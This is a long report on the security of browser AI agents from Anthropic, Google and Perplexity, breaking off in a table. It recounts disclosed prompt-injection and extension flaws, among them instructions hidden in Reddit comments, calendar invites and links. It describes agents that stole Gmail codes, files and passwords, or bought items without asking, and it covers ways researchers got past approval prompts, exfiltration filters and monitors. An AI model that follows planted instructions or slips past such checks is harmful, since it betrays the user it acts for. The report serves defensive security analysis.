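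The comparison works best when the request is narrow. A user who tells Claude to "sort out my inbox" gives the classifier much less to compare against, since forwarding a message might be part of sorting. The classifier can also see the latest screenshot, and Anthropic can keep a copy. The screenshot helps the classifier judge what a click would do, but also exposes it to whatever an attacker has put on the screen. Google's design for Chrome avoids this exposure by giving its reviewing model a description of the action without the page.

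In November 2025 Anthropic wrote that human researchers consistently outperformed automated systems at discovering creative attacks. A month later OpenAI presented its automated attacker as the centre of its defence of Atlas. The difference between the companies had narrowed by August 2026, when Anthropic was using both people and software to find new attacks and promising more sophisticated automation.

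Anthropic said these defences made it confident enough to declare general availability. On its newest test, at most 0.3% of attacks succeeded against its latest models with all the safeguards on, so by its own measure the company had met the condition it set in August 2025.

### Three flaws in the extension

While Anthropic was reporting lower attack rates, outside researchers found that other software could give Claude orders directly, without having to fool it with the content of a web page. The first flaw, ShadowPrompt, let a malicious website send Claude instructions as if the user had typed them. The user only had to visit the site and would see nothing. Koi, which sells tools for monitoring browser extensions, reported the flaw to Anthropic on 26 December 2025, eight days after the extension opened to all paid plans. Koi demonstrated stealing access to a Google account and wrote that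 an attacker could also send emails as the victim.

The extension had accepted messages from more of Anthropic's web addresses than it needed to, and one of them hosted another company's code, which also had a weakness. Anthropic confirmed the report within a day and fixed the extension on 15 January 2026 by limiting it to messages from a single address. It closed the report on 27 January, then reopened it two days later because people with older versions were still exposed. The other company fixed its code on 19 February. The flaw became public in March, when The Hacker News (2026) covered it. Koi praised the speed of Anthropic's response.

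Anthropic handled the next flaw, known as ClaudeBleed, less well. LayerX reported it on 27 April 2026. Any other extension in the same browser, even one with no special permissions, could give Claude instructions, because Claude in Chrome checked which website a message came from but not what had sent it. In its tests, LayerX got Claude to share a private Google Drive file with an outsider, send an email and take source code from a private repository. LayerX could also forge the user's approval, because Claude in Chrome did not firmly tie each approval to a particular action.

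Anthropic replied on 28 April that it already knew of the problem and would remove the affected code in a coming version. According to LayerX, the version released on 6 May kept the code and added approval requests. LayerX found a way round these requests "shortly after release". An attacker could start a session that behaved as if the user had chosen "Act without asking". SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in Claude Extension for Chrome Exposes AI Agent to Takeover* likewise described the fix as partial.

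Manifold Security, an AI security firm, reported two more flaws on 21 May. One let another extension fake a click that started any of nine ready-made Claude tasks. According to TechRadar (2026), Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day but left the affected code unchanged through eight updates. The flaws arose from Anthropic's earlier repair in May, which limited outside callers to a fixed set of tasks instead of free instructions. Manifold showed that those callers could still start the tasks. An attacker could use the tasks to read Gmail messages, Google Docs and calendar entries, according to OODA Loop's *Unpatched Claude for Chrome Flaw Lets Extensions Read Gmail, Calendar*.

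The Hacker News (2026) corroborated the security firm's report in July by unpacking the current version of the extension, 1.0.80, and confirming that both mechanisms were still there. It reported no patch as of 14 July. IANS's *Unpatched Claude for Chrome Flaw Could Give Attackers Access to Gmail, Calendar* (2026) still described the flaws as unpatched on 20 July. Users in what was then the default mode would see a request for approval before a faked task ran, but those who had chosen "Act without asking" would not.

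It is unclear whether Anthropic fixed these flaws before general availability, five weeks later. Its launch announcement of 26 August covers prompt injection but does not mention them. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), as of 4 September, do not list a fix either, but they also omit the January fix for ShadowPrompt, so the omission is weak evidence that the flaws remained. The rebuilt side panel may have replaced some of the affected code, but Anthropic has not said so.

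### What injection tests leave out

Anthropic's attack success rate covers only instructions planted in the content Claude reads, so even a perfect score would not have revealed these three flaws. In all three, the instruction reached Claude through a channel the extension trusted. Training Claude to distrust web pages does little when an instruction appears to come from the user, and the probes scan web content, not the user's requests.

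The classifier might do better, but it has a similar gap. It compares each action with what the user asked for, and in these cases the attacker had supplied the request. An instruction to share a file would therefore match the act of sharing it. The classifier also looks for signs of data theft, so it could still have stopped some of LayerX's demonstrations, which took place before Anthropic added the automatic mode. Manual approval had been an obstacle to Manifold's faked tasks, though LayerX had got past an earlier form of it. When Anthropic made automatic approval the default, it replaced manual approval with a check whose record against such flaws is unknown.

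ClaudeBleed and the Manifold flaws required the victim to have a malicious extension installed already. Koi and LayerX described demonstrations, not attacks on real users, and companies that sell browser security have an interest in alarming findings. A beta is also meant to let outsiders find such problems before a product is declared finished. That process worked for ShadowPrompt, and Anthropic fixed the extension in 20 days.

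But Anthropic had already opened the beta to all its paying customers when the first of these reports arrived, so the small pilot did not limit how many people the flaws exposed. A flaw of this kind can work against anyone running an affected version until they receive a fix, rather than succeeding in a small percentage of attempts, so a falling attack rate does not measure the risk from such flaws.

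In August 2025 Anthropic wrote that "some vulnerabilities remain to be fixed" before the extension could become generally available. It meant prompt injection, but the wording also covers flaws in the extension itself. On that reading, Anthropic would have had to resolve Manifold's report before 26 August 2026, or at least state publicly where the repair stood. Outsiders could also have verified a fix more easily than an internal attack rate, since The Hacker News had been able to check for the flaws by unpacking the extension.

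## Google: from Project Mariner to auto browse in Chrome

In December 2024, a month before OpenAI released Operator, Google began much as Anthropic did, with a small group of testers and an extension that worked in the user's own Chrome browser. In May 2025 it moved the agent to remote computers, and in January 2026 it brought browsing back to the user's machine with auto browse, a feature built into Chrome. Shortly before that launch, it published a design meant to contain the agent even if a malicious page had fooled the model.

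### Project Mariner and Gemini Agent

Project Mariner was a research prototype from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. In *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, the laboratory's chief executive, Hassabis (2024), wrote that "trusted testers" were starting to try it through an experimental Chrome extension. Mariner could type, scroll and click only in the active tab, and it asked for final confirmation before sensitive actions such as a purchase. It scored 83.5% on WebVoyager, a test of agents on real websites, but Hassabis acknowledged that it was slow and not always accurate. He described Google's approach to agents as "exploratory and gradual".

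Under the active-tab rule, the agent worked where the user was already looking, which made supervision almost automatic but kept the user from doing much else in the browser. Google dropped the rule in May 2025, when Pichai's *Google I/O 2025* (2025) announced that Mariner could handle several tasks at once. Users could also show it a task and have it plan similar ones later. Subscribers to AI Ultra, a new US plan at $249.99 a month, could run up to ten tasks at once, according to Thurrott's *AI Mode in Search, New Gemini Features* (2025). Few people can watch ten tasks, so users had to rely more on the confirmation step before sensitive actions.

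Mariner now ran on virtual machines (simulated computers in the cloud), which left the user's computer free. European users had no access, according to ITdaily's *Google Rolls out Project Mariner* (2025). Mariner could still see the user's open Chrome tabs through an extension, according to TestingCatalog's *Google expands Project Mariner access to more Ultra subscribers* (2025), which dates the rollout to 9 June. In one demonstration on Google DeepMind's *Project Mariner* page, it searches an email inbox for a furniture order, then goes to Taskrabbit to find someone to assemble the furniture. In January 2026 Google still called Mariner a research prototype and offered it only to US Ultra subscribers.

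Google had launched a second agent for the same subscribers on 18 November 2025, according to Android Authority's *Google debuts Gemini Agent* (2025). Gemini Agent worked inside the Gemini chatbot and could use Gmail and Calendar as well as the web. In an example from Google's *Gemini 3 brings upgraded smarts and new capabilities to the Gemini app*, a user asks for a rental car under $80 a day. The agent finds the flight details in the user's email, compares cars and prepares the booking. Google designed the agent to ask for confirmation before making purchases or sending messages.

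Google closed Mariner on 4 May 2026, according to a notice on the project's landing page reported in Digital Trends' *Google pulls the plug on Project Mariner* (2026). The notice directed users to Gemini Agent (APH Networks, *Google Closes Project Mariner, Web Browsing AI Shut Down Earlier This Week*, 2026). Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026) reports that Google had moved staff off the project in March and was folding its features into other products. It also mentions that agents that work from screenshots need a lot of computing power. Mariner had run for 17 months and was still a prototype.

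### The December 2025 security design

On 8 December 2025, seven weeks before auto browse launched, Parker explained how Chrome would restrain its agent. Google designed the restraints on the assumption that a malicious page can fool the model that reads it. Google trains that model, the planner, on known attacks and uses techniques that make it strongly prefer the user's instructions to anything on the page. Because these defenses can fail, several other checks stand between the planner and the browser.

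The first is the User Alignment Critic, the reviewing model described earlier. Google built it with Gemini, and it receives a description of each proposed action but not the page. If it rejects an action, it sends feedback to the planner, which tries a different plan. After repeated rejections, the planner can hand control back to the user.

The second check restricts the agent to certain origins. An origin is roughly the address a browser uses to tell one site from another. For each task, a "gating function" approves one set of origins for reading only and another where the agent may also click and type. Content from any other origin never reaches the model. For example, if a shopping page included an advertisement loaded from an unapproved site, the user would see it but the agent would not. The agent can send what it has read only to origins where it may click and type. The planner can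 request more origins, but the gating function must approve them, and it does not see untrusted web content either.

The agent also needs the user's confirmation before it opens a site on Chrome's list of sensitive sites, such as those for banking or personal medical information, and before Google's password manager signs it in anywhere. Before a payment, a message or another consequential action, it should ask for permission or have the user complete the step.

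Parker's illustrations show the agent looking for T-shirts and adding them to a cart. In the released product, according to Google, the user first reviews a plan and clicks to start it. The gating function then allows the agent to act on the clothing shop's site, because adding items to the cart requires clicking. The planner reads the page and proposes adding a shirt. The critic compares a description of that action with the user's request and approves it, and Chrome clicks the button. A log beside the page lists each step as it happens.

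Suppose a customer review on the page contains a hidden instruction to fetch something from the user's email. A classifier scans each page for injections while the planner works, and it may detect the instruction and stop the agent from acting on it. If the classifier misses the instruction and the planner follows it, the agent has to open the mail site. A variant of the critic checks any new origin before Chrome loads it, and it should reject the mail site as unrelated to buying a T-shirt. Chrome's restriction on made-up web addresses, mentioned earlier, guards against another way of stealing data.

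If the shop requires a login, the agent asks before using the saved password. At the payment page it stops and shows a "Take over task" button, and the user checks the order and pays.

A subtler attack could get further. If the planted review persuaded the planner to choose a particular overpriced shirt, the agent would stay on an approved site and put a shirt in the cart, as the user had asked. The critic would have little reason to object, since it cannot see the review. Only the user, looking at the cart, would be likely to notice. Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context than the planner, but argues that it has a simpler job. This design is better suited to preventing theft, where the action itself usually looks wrong, than to preventing manipulation.

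The checks also differ in reliability. Ordinary program code enforces the list of sensitive sites and the restriction on web addresses, so an attacker's instructions cannot override them. The critic and the classifier are models and can make mistakes. For payments and messages, Parker promises only that the agent "will try to pause".

Google's automated systems build malicious test sites to find gaps, starting from attacks that its security researchers wrote. They focus on routes that could reach many people, such as social media posts and advertisements, and on lasting harm, such as lost money or stolen credentials. Google uses the attack success rates from these tests to judge each change to the software, though Parker's post does not give the figures. The company also pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a breach of the agent's security boundaries.

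### How much of the design has shipped

The first version left out the design's limits on what the agent could read. The agent could presumably still read an advertisement from an unrelated site, including any instructions hidden in it, though where it could click or type was limited. Parker explained that Google left out the reading limits because it could not strike the right balance without seeing how users' tasks ran into the limits. He expected to adjust the limits to reduce friction and improve security.

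Google has not clearly said whether it has since added the read-only set. According to its help page in August 2026, auto browse restricts itself to the websites and actions relevant to the task, which would be true with or without that set. In *Future Mode Part 2*, a 4 August post for business customers, Berschadski (2026) writes that Google is "extending" the origin limits to agents, but does not distinguish reading from acting. The cautious assumption is that the agent can still read more than the full design would allow.

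Berschadski describes additional controls for employers. Companies that pay for Chrome Enterprise Premium can apply their rules against data leaks to the agent as well as to staff, and the agent cannot reach data the employee has no right to see. Chrome's browsing history also marks the pages the agent opened in the background.

### Auto browse reaches paying subscribers

Google launched auto browse on 28 January 2026, the day Bloomberg Law published *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). Tabriz, who runs Chrome, wrote in *The new era of browsing* that it was a preview for US subscribers to AI Pro and AI Ultra, and that testers had used it to book appointments, collect tax documents, file expense reports and renew a driving licence faster.

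Google had opened a browser agent to subscribers on AI Pro, which costs $19.99 a month according to PPC Land (2026), much less than the plan Mariner required. The agent could also use sites where the user was already signed in. Google thus expanded both the audience and the agent's access to accounts in one release, whereas OpenAI had started Operator in a separate browser with no logins.

The daily caps of 20 tasks for Pro subscribers and 200 for Ultra limit how many tasks can go wrong overall, and probably Google's costs. But they do little to protect an individual user, since one hijacked task could expose a mailbox.

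As of late August 2026, the help page lists more steps that involve the user than the December design did. As with payments, the agent may ask the user to take over when a task requires accepting terms of service or creating an account. It also aims to ask for confirmation before it starts a task, changes the user's data or schedules an event. Google still calls the agent experimental and says the most important protection is the user's monitoring.

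Google receives the content of the agent's tab because the model runs in the cloud, according to an Ars Technica report reposted in aggregoctt's *Google begins rolling out Chrome's "Auto Browse" AI agent today*. A spokesperson declined to give specifics when asked whether Google would use that content to train models. The origin limits restrict what a hostile website can obtain but don't limit what Google receives.

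On 18 August 2026 Google brought auto browse to Chrome on Android phones, again for US Pro and Ultra subscribers. Android Central's *Gemini's auto-browse in Chrome is finally here for Android* describes the agent looking for a pet bowl on the shopping site Chewy and waiting while the user chooses how to customise it. Kanchwala (2026), in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*, reported that by 15 October the feature had reached Pro and Ultra subscribers in India, on desktop and Android, but only on devices set to English. Kanchwala pointed out that this excluded many Indians who use their phones in Hindi or a regional language.

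### Gemini Spark and the countries left out

On 19 May 2026, Google launched Gemini Spark, an agent that works in the background on longer or repeated tasks. It can use Gmail, Google Docs and other connected apps as well as the web. At first it had only a remote browser, according to Li in *Gemini Spark can now use Chrome to auto browse*. Users need a personal Google account and must turn on a setting that lets Google keep their activity, according to PPC Land.

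Google added countries and plans in stages. The table combines PPC Land's report of the launch, the dated entries in Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026), and the July announcement, *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome* (Coimbra and Dsilva, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access to Spark | Where Google withheld it |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Users in the United States | All other countries |
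| 17 June | Users in most countries where Gemini's apps work | Australia, Canada, European Economic Area, Hong Kong, India, Japan, Nigeria, South Korea, Switzerland, United Kingdom |
| 14 July | Ultra subscribers, in every language Gemini's apps support | European Economic Area, Nigeria, Switzerland, United Kingdom |
| 16 July | Pro subscribers in the United States, in English | No change |
| 30 July | Pro subscribers in over 160 more countries | No change |

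Gemini Spark was still unavailable in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Nigeria, Switzerland and the United Kingdom on 24 October 2026, according to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*. Google gave no reason. PPC Land noted that the company has elsewhere blamed EU rules for delays, but EU rules alone could not explain the exclusion of Nigeria or the United Kingdom. OpenAI's dots launched with similar European exclusions.

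On 30 July Google also connected Spark to Chrome. With the user's permission, Spark could now use auto browse in their own browser, with their logged-in accounts and saved passwords. Coimbra and Dsilva's examples were scheduling apartment viewings and starting a flight booking. Google launched this first in the United States and set no date for other regions, so the new Pro subscribers elsewhere got Spark without its most sensitive permission, access to their logged-in browser.

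Chrome asks the user once per device before connecting to Spark, and Spark asks for confirmation before every task that involves web browsing. The computer has to stay awake with Chrome running. If the user shuts it down, Spark may continue in the remote browser, where it stops at sign-in pages until the user takes over. The remote browser stores cookies for later sessions, so it can accumulate logins, as OpenAI's cloud browser does.

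When a user presses Stop in Chrome's side panel, Spark stops using that browser but may try to finish the task another way, such as through the remote browser or a different tool. To cancel the whole task, the user has to press Stop in Spark itself. Someone who has just seen the agent do something alarming could press Stop in Chrome without realizing that the task may continue.

Spark can run up to 15 tasks at once. Users can schedule a task for a set time or have it start when something happens, such as a flight delay. Google warns that a user who is offline may not be able to stop a scheduled task from doing something unintended, and advises against scheduling anything sensitive. Spark asks for confirmation before web tasks, which should prevent much of this because a browsing task would have to wait for an answer. But Spark's schedules also cover work in connected apps, and Google says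 only that some tasks may require confirmation.

Android Authority's *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome* (2026) welcomes the idea of handing over chores but expresses hesitation about letting an assistant log in to personal accounts, given how many passwords, payment methods and signed-in sites people keep in Chrome.

### Google's case for limits in the browser

Parker argues that Google should extend Chrome's existing separation between websites to agents. The browser itself can decide which sites an agent may use and can withhold data from the model, and Parker argues that people can audit and reason about these limits. A company that relies mainly on training its model to refuse bad instructions has to hope that the training generalises to new attacks.

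Berschadski makes a related argument to businesses, that the browser already holds the employee's identity, permissions and open documents, so the company's existing rules can cover the agent too. In his account, the agent does the tedious work, but Chrome requires human approval before a high-stakes action such as a financial transaction, a finalised contract or a mass email.

The argument is strongest for limits that software can check without understanding the task. Chrome can reliably tell whether an address is on a list or a site is in an approved set, but it is harder to tell whether an email to a colleague is the one the user wanted. Protection then depends on the critic's judgement and the user's attention, much as it does in Anthropic's product. The origin limits also don't help against an attack that stays within one permitted site.

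### Purchases and the last step

The promise to keep the user in charge of payments came into question on 14 May 2026, five days before Spark launched. Android Authority's *Google’s upcoming 'Gemini Spark' could soon book your flights* (2026) described a leaked onboarding screen warning that Spark could in some situations share sensitive information or make purchases without asking. At launch, Google said that Spark would ask before spending money or sending emails, according to Yellow's *Google's Gemini Spark Promises Real Agentic Work, But Privacy Fears Follow*.

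The warning may have described something Google planned to allow, or it may have been a legal caution that the confirmations could fail. Google's later help pages fit the second reading better. They describe confirmation before a purchase as the intended behaviour, and the auto browse page lists an unapproved purchase among the agent's possible mistakes. Google also tells users there that they are responsible for the agent's actions, "including mistakes and unexpected results like purchases".

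Google also describes the pause differently for its two products. According to the auto browse page, the user finalises any transaction. According to the Spark page, Spark should confirm purchases with the user, who may have to take control to enter payment details. Coimbra and Dsilva wrote in July that Spark hands the task back at payment, which matches the stricter auto browse rule. The difference would matter at a shop that already stores the user's card, where one approved click could complete the order.

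Neither help page sets a limit on how much an agent may spend. A bank, shop or payment system could impose one, but on Google's side the user's protection is the pause. If the pause fails, a spending limit would reduce the loss. Kanchwala suggests that users set one themselves by giving the agent a payment card with a low limit.

Google is also building a way to make purchases that does not rely on an agent clicking through shop websites. In January 2026 it announced the Universal Commerce Protocol, a shared standard for purchases by AI agents that it developed with retailers and shopping platforms including Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair and Target. Tabriz wrote that Chrome would support it but did not mention spending limits. Google also said it would add a checkout to Gemini, much as OpenAI had done in ChatGPT.

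Android Authority (2026) reported on 4 February that US Senator Elizabeth Warren had questioned Google about the checkout. She was concerned that Google could exploit users' data, manipulate them into paying more or favour its retail partners over competitors. A confirmation can't address those concerns, because a user who approves a purchase sees the item and its price, but not any cheaper offer that the agent left out.

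### The flaw in the Gemini panel

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a serious flaw in Chrome's side panel, where users talk to Gemini. A browser extension with basic permissions could take over the panel, then switch on the camera and microphone without consent, take screenshots of websites and access files on the computer. The victim only had to have the malicious extension installed and open the panel.

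Chrome had given the panel these powers so that Gemini could help with complex tasks. Extensions are allowed to alter many web pages, and altering the Gemini website in an ordinary tab would have given an attacker no special powers. But Chrome also loaded that website inside the panel, where it had the extra powers, and failed to stop extensions from altering it there.

This flaw is directly relevant to Google's case because it was in the browser. The critic and the origin limits protect against a planner that a web page has misled. They would probably have done little against an extension that had already taken over the panel and could use its powers without going through the planner. Malwarebytes' *Chrome flaw let extensions hijack Gemini’s camera, mic, and file access* (2026) concludes more broadly that AI browsers are stepping outside the isolation that used to contain such extensions.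 Anthropic's ClaudeBleed flaw similarly let one extension exploit the trust placed in an AI assistant.

Unit 42 reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and Google released a fix in early January 2026, about three weeks before launching auto browse. The flaw therefore did not expose auto browse users with up-to-date browsers, but it had exposed earlier users of the panel. Unit 42 demonstrated the attack but did not describe any real victims. Its parent company sells a browser marketed as protection against malicious extensions.

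Google took about ten weeks to produce that fix, compared with 20 days for Anthropic to repair ShadowPrompt. Parker counts Chrome's automatic updates among the agent's defences because they deliver fixes to users quickly, but they don't shorten the time it takes to develop a fix.

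## Perplexity: Comet's quick release and the fixes that followed disclosed exploits

Perplexity built its agent into its own browser, Comet, which runs on Chromium, the open-source software underneath Chrome. The assistant acts in the same windows where the user reads email and shops. Perplexity released Comet to a small group in July 2025 and to everyone, for free, less than three months later. Outside researchers reported serious flaws during those months and through the following winter, and Perplexity added several of Comet's limits after these reports.

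### From a $200 plan to a free download

Perplexity launched Comet on 9 July 2025 for subscribers to Max, its $200-a-month plan, and for some people on a waitlist. According to PPC Land, Perplexity had planned the launch for May. Over the summer it put a separate copy of the assistant in every new tab. On 2 October it dropped the waitlist and let anyone in the world download the desktop browser. In the announcement, which TestingCatalog (2025) reproduced, Perplexity said millions of people had joined the waitlist in 84 days.

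The free version included the assistant that clicks and types in a tab. Paying subscribers also got the Background Assistant, which works on several long tasks at once while the user does something else, according to ETCentric's *Perplexity Comet Browser Free Globally and Coming to Mobile* (2025). Max subscribers could also copy an Email Assistant into a thread to schedule a meeting or draft a reply. Whether or not Perplexity intended it, this limited the agents that people were least likely to watch to a smaller group.

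Comet next came to Android phones, as Bloomberg Government's *Perplexity Debuts AI Browser on Mobile, Extending Google Rivalry* (2025) reported on 20 November. Beejoli Shah, a Perplexity spokesperson, said that an iPhone version would follow "any day now" and that many phone makers and mobile networks were asking to include Comet in their products. Engadget's *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*, from November 2026, dates both phone versions to a year after the desktop release. That can't be right for Android, but it suggests that the iPhone version took longer than Shah expected.

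### What the assistant could do in a signed-in browser

Comet's assistant sits in a sidebar beside the page. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), an account of a security audit that Perplexity commissioned, reports that the assistant could read the page, search the browsing history and operate the browser much as a person would. Some features needed more access, which PPC Land lists as viewing the screen, sending email, reading contacts and changing calendar events.

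In a demonstration five days after the launch, the assistant tracked packages through FedEx's customer service chat and dealt with human staff. That November, PPC Land reported that the assistant could also search Amazon and buy products in the user's own account, with the login details stored on the user's device.

TechSpot describes Comet's connections to email and calendar services as opt-in, and users could revoke them in Perplexity's settings. But even if a user declined the Gmail connection, the assistant could open Gmail like any other site when the user was signed in to it in the browser. Several of the attacks below used this access.

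It is harder to establish what Comet asked users before acting, because its behaviour varied from one attempt to the next. *Scamlexity* describes tests of Comet by Guardio, which makes anti-scam software. At the time, Guardio considered Comet the only publicly available browser that carried out tasks by itself, so the tests predate OpenAI's release of Atlas.

Guardio built a fake Walmart shop and told Comet to buy an Apple Watch there. In some runs Comet refused because it suspected a scam, and in others it asked the user to complete the checkout. In still others, it filled in the saved address and credit card and placed the order without asking. Guardio did not publish how often each outcome occurred.

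In a second test, an email from a newly created address imitated a message from the bank Wells Fargo. Comet marked it as a task from the bank, opened its link and helped the user fill in the login form on a real phishing site. In the last test, text invisible to the user led the assistant to click a button on a fake CAPTCHA page (a check that a visitor is human). The click downloaded a file, which Guardio had made harmless.

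Only the CAPTCHA test involved prompt injection. The fake shop and the bank email were ordinary scams aimed at people, and they worked because the assistant handled the steps where a person might have noticed the wrong shop or the sender's address. Google and Anthropic now have software that compares each action with the user's request, but such a check would have done little about the shop, since the user had asked for a purchase. A mandatory pause before payment would at least have given the user a chance to look. Guardio does not mention any reply or fix from Perplexity.

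### The audit before launch

Perplexity had looked for weaknesses of this sort before it released Comet. It hired Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, to attack the assistant in an April 2025 audit. The auditors first mapped how data could move between the user's computer, which held the cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, where the assistant's sessions ran. They then looked for ways a malicious page could use those paths to steal private data.

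They found several. In each, the user asked for a summary of a page the attacker controlled, and the assistant sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server. The page contained text disguised as something the assistant had reason to obey, such as guidance on how to summarise the page, a security check, a system message or a request from the user.

The assistant obeyed one fake warning that contained typing errors the auditors had made by accident. When the auditors corrected the spelling, the assistant recognised the warning as a fraud. A single failed attack therefore proves little about a model's defences, since a trivial change in wording may reverse the outcome.

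Trail of Bits published the findings on 20 February 2026, ten months after the audit. It included a statement from Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, that the work had helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". That may well be true of the particular exploits, but 16 days after the launch the assistant still had the underlying weakness of treating text on a page as instructions from its user.

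### Brave's two reports

Brave, which makes a rival browser and was building an agent for it, found the flaw. Chaikin and Sahib explain in *Agentic Browser Security* that Comet passed part of a page to the model without separating it from the user's request. Brave hid instructions in a Reddit comment. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the assistant, with no further input, looked up the email address on the user's Perplexity account, fetched a one-time login code from their Gmail and posted both as a reply to the comment. The attacker could then take over the Perplexity account.

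Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. Perplexity acknowledged the report and released a fix on 27 July, but Brave found the next day that the fix was incomplete. By 13 August Brave's tests suggested that the flaw was gone, and Brave published its findings on 20 August. It then tested again, found that Perplexity had still not fully stopped this kind of attack, and reported the problem again.

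Two days is fast for a first fix, but blocking one attack does not change a design in which the model receives the page and the user's request together. Chaikin and Sahib recommended separating the two, checking each proposed action independently against the request, and always asking the user before sensitive steps such as sending an email. They also wanted browsers to keep the agent separate from ordinary browsing, so that nobody could start it by accident. Summarizing a Reddit thread, for example, doesn't require an assistant that can open the user's mailbox.

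On 1 October 2025 Brave reported another flaw in Comet. Users could take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it, and the assistant obeyed instructions written in text too faint for a person to notice. On 2 October, the day Comet became free, Brave told Perplexity that it intended to publish, and did so on 21 October. Chaikin and Sahib's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* records no reply or fix. Brave had given Perplexity less than three weeks, so this is not strong evidence of neglect.

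### Reports that Perplexity first marked down

LayerX, which later found ClaudeBleed, discovered that an attacker could put instructions for Comet in a link's web address. The user only had to click the link. The assistant then gathered information from its memory of the user and from connected services such as Gmail and Calendar, and sent it to the attacker. Perplexity had a filter to stop sensitive data from leaving, but LayerX got past it by encoding the data first.

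LayerX submitted its findings on 27 August 2025, and CyberInsider mentions a second report, on data theft, submitted the following day. Perplexity replied that it saw no security impact and marked both reports "not applicable". LayerX published its findings in October.

Perplexity seems to have changed its mind afterwards. Hake (2025), in *CometJacking*, quotes a spokesperson who told TIME that the original report was vague, and that the company had since investigated, deployed a fix and had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. This account is second-hand, and LayerX's own post mentions only the rejection.

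*Perplexing* (2025), published on 6 October by ActiveFence, another security company, described hidden prompts that could make Comet show users phishing links. ActiveFence later added that Perplexity had reassessed the flaw after the first disclosure and classified it as more serious. So Perplexity twice underrated a report and later corrected itself. A company that depends on outsiders to find its flaws needs to judge their reports correctly, because it can't start on a patch until it accepts that the flaw exists.

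### SquareX and the hidden extensions

SquareX, a browser security firm, was worried about what Comet could do to the computer it ran on. Comet had two built-in extensions that users could not switch off because they did not appear in the browser's list of extensions. One could run commands on the computer through a function with little public documentation. The function was part of Comet's support for the Model Context Protocol, a standard that connects AI applications to outside data and tools.

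Only Perplexity's own websites could communicate with the extensions. But SquareX argued that anyone who compromised one of those sites, or one of the extensions, could take control of users' machines and, for example, install ransomware. According to Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks*, SquareX notified Perplexity on 4 November 2025, heard nothing and published on 19 November. Perplexity then disabled the function in an unannounced update.

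In SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability*, a Perplexity spokesperson called SquareX's work "fake security research" and said that the company had made the change out of an abundance of caution. The spokesperson pointed out that SquareX's video showed a person loading the malicious extension by hand. Perplexity also said that users set up such local tools themselves and must confirm any further command. It said that it could not open SquareX's bug report and received no answer when it asked for access.

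SquareX replied that it had loaded the extension by hand only to demonstrate what the function allowed without attacking Perplexity itself. It said that its researchers saw no consent prompt and that the attack worked on every Mac and Windows copy of Comet without any setup. The two companies contradict each other on the facts, and the press accounts do not resolve the dispute.

Perplexity and SquareX disagree less about the danger than their language suggests. A random web page could not have exploited the function, because an attacker would have needed a way into Perplexity's systems or some other foothold. SquareX saw no evidence that Perplexity was misusing the function. But a breach at Perplexity could have let attackers into its users' computers. Perplexity removed that risk, at least for the time being, by switching the function off, and SquareX expected the assistant's other features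 to keep working.

### Zenity and the block on local files

Zenity Labs, the research team of an AI security company, found two attacks that began with a calendar invitation. The invitation looked like a normal meeting but had hidden instructions much further down, and the user asked Comet to accept it. In the attack that Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes, Comet then searched the user's computer, opened a file containing passwords and sent its contents to the attacker by loading a web address that included them.

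The other attack targeted 1Password, which Perplexity had announced as a partner in September 2025. The 1Password extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default and automatically signed the user in to the 1Password website, as The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* explains. The assistant could read out stored passwords, or change the account's main password and give the attacker the whole account, without telling the user about anything unusual. A second login factor would have prevented the takeover but not the theft of individual passwords.

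Zenity reported the file attack on 22 October 2025 and the 1Password attack on 3 November. On 21 November Bugcrowd, a platform that handles bug reports for companies, raised the file attack to its top severity level. Perplexity first contacted Zenity on 4 December, six weeks after the first report. It released a fix for the file attack on 23 January 2026, but Zenity got around it within four days. Perplexity issued a second patch on 11 February, which Zenity confirmed two days later.

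Zenity had extended its publication deadline from 90 to 120 days to allow for this, and published in March. Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* also reported that Perplexity had dealt with the problem before then.

Zenity praised the fix for local files because it doesn't rely on the model. Comet's code now stops the assistant from opening files on the user's computer, although the user still can. A hidden instruction may convince the model to try reading a file as part of accepting a meeting, but the code that carries out the model's actions checks only the address and refuses, however persuasive the instruction is. Zenity described this as treating the agent itself as untrusted. The same reasoning lies behind Chrome's fixed lists.

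Perplexity made three other changes in February, which Zenity Labs considered less reliable or less complete. Perplexity improved its detection of this kind of injection, but attackers can look for wordings it misses. It made the assistant ask more often before sensitive actions, which adds to the problem of people clicking "allow" without reading. It also let users list websites where the assistant may not act at all.

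That last measure is as firm as the block on files. It would have stopped the whole 1Password attack if the user had listed 1Password, but Comet's list starts empty. 1Password also added settings that stop the automatic sign-in and make its extension ask before filling in a password, but these are also off by default. Zenity urged both companies to make their strongest protections the default, since the people most exposed are those who don't know about the risk.

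A fixed block also stops only the cases its code covers. The January patch failed because its code did not recognise another way of writing a file address, so bypassing it did not require a new way to fool the model. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, an overview that also covers attacks on other companies' agents, reports a second bypass of the same kind. Zenity disclosed it to Perplexity but does not give a date or mention a fix.

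These are ordinary programming errors that engineers can correct one by one, unlike a model's tendency to be deceived. A rule that let the assistant open only a few named kinds of address would probably leave fewer gaps than one that listed the kinds it may not open.

### The releases beside the reports

The table shows which reports Perplexity had already received each time it gave more people access to Comet.

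| Release | Reports Perplexity had received |
|---|---|
| 9 July 2025: Max subscribers and part of the waitlist | Trail of Bits' findings from April, which Perplexity says it had dealt with |
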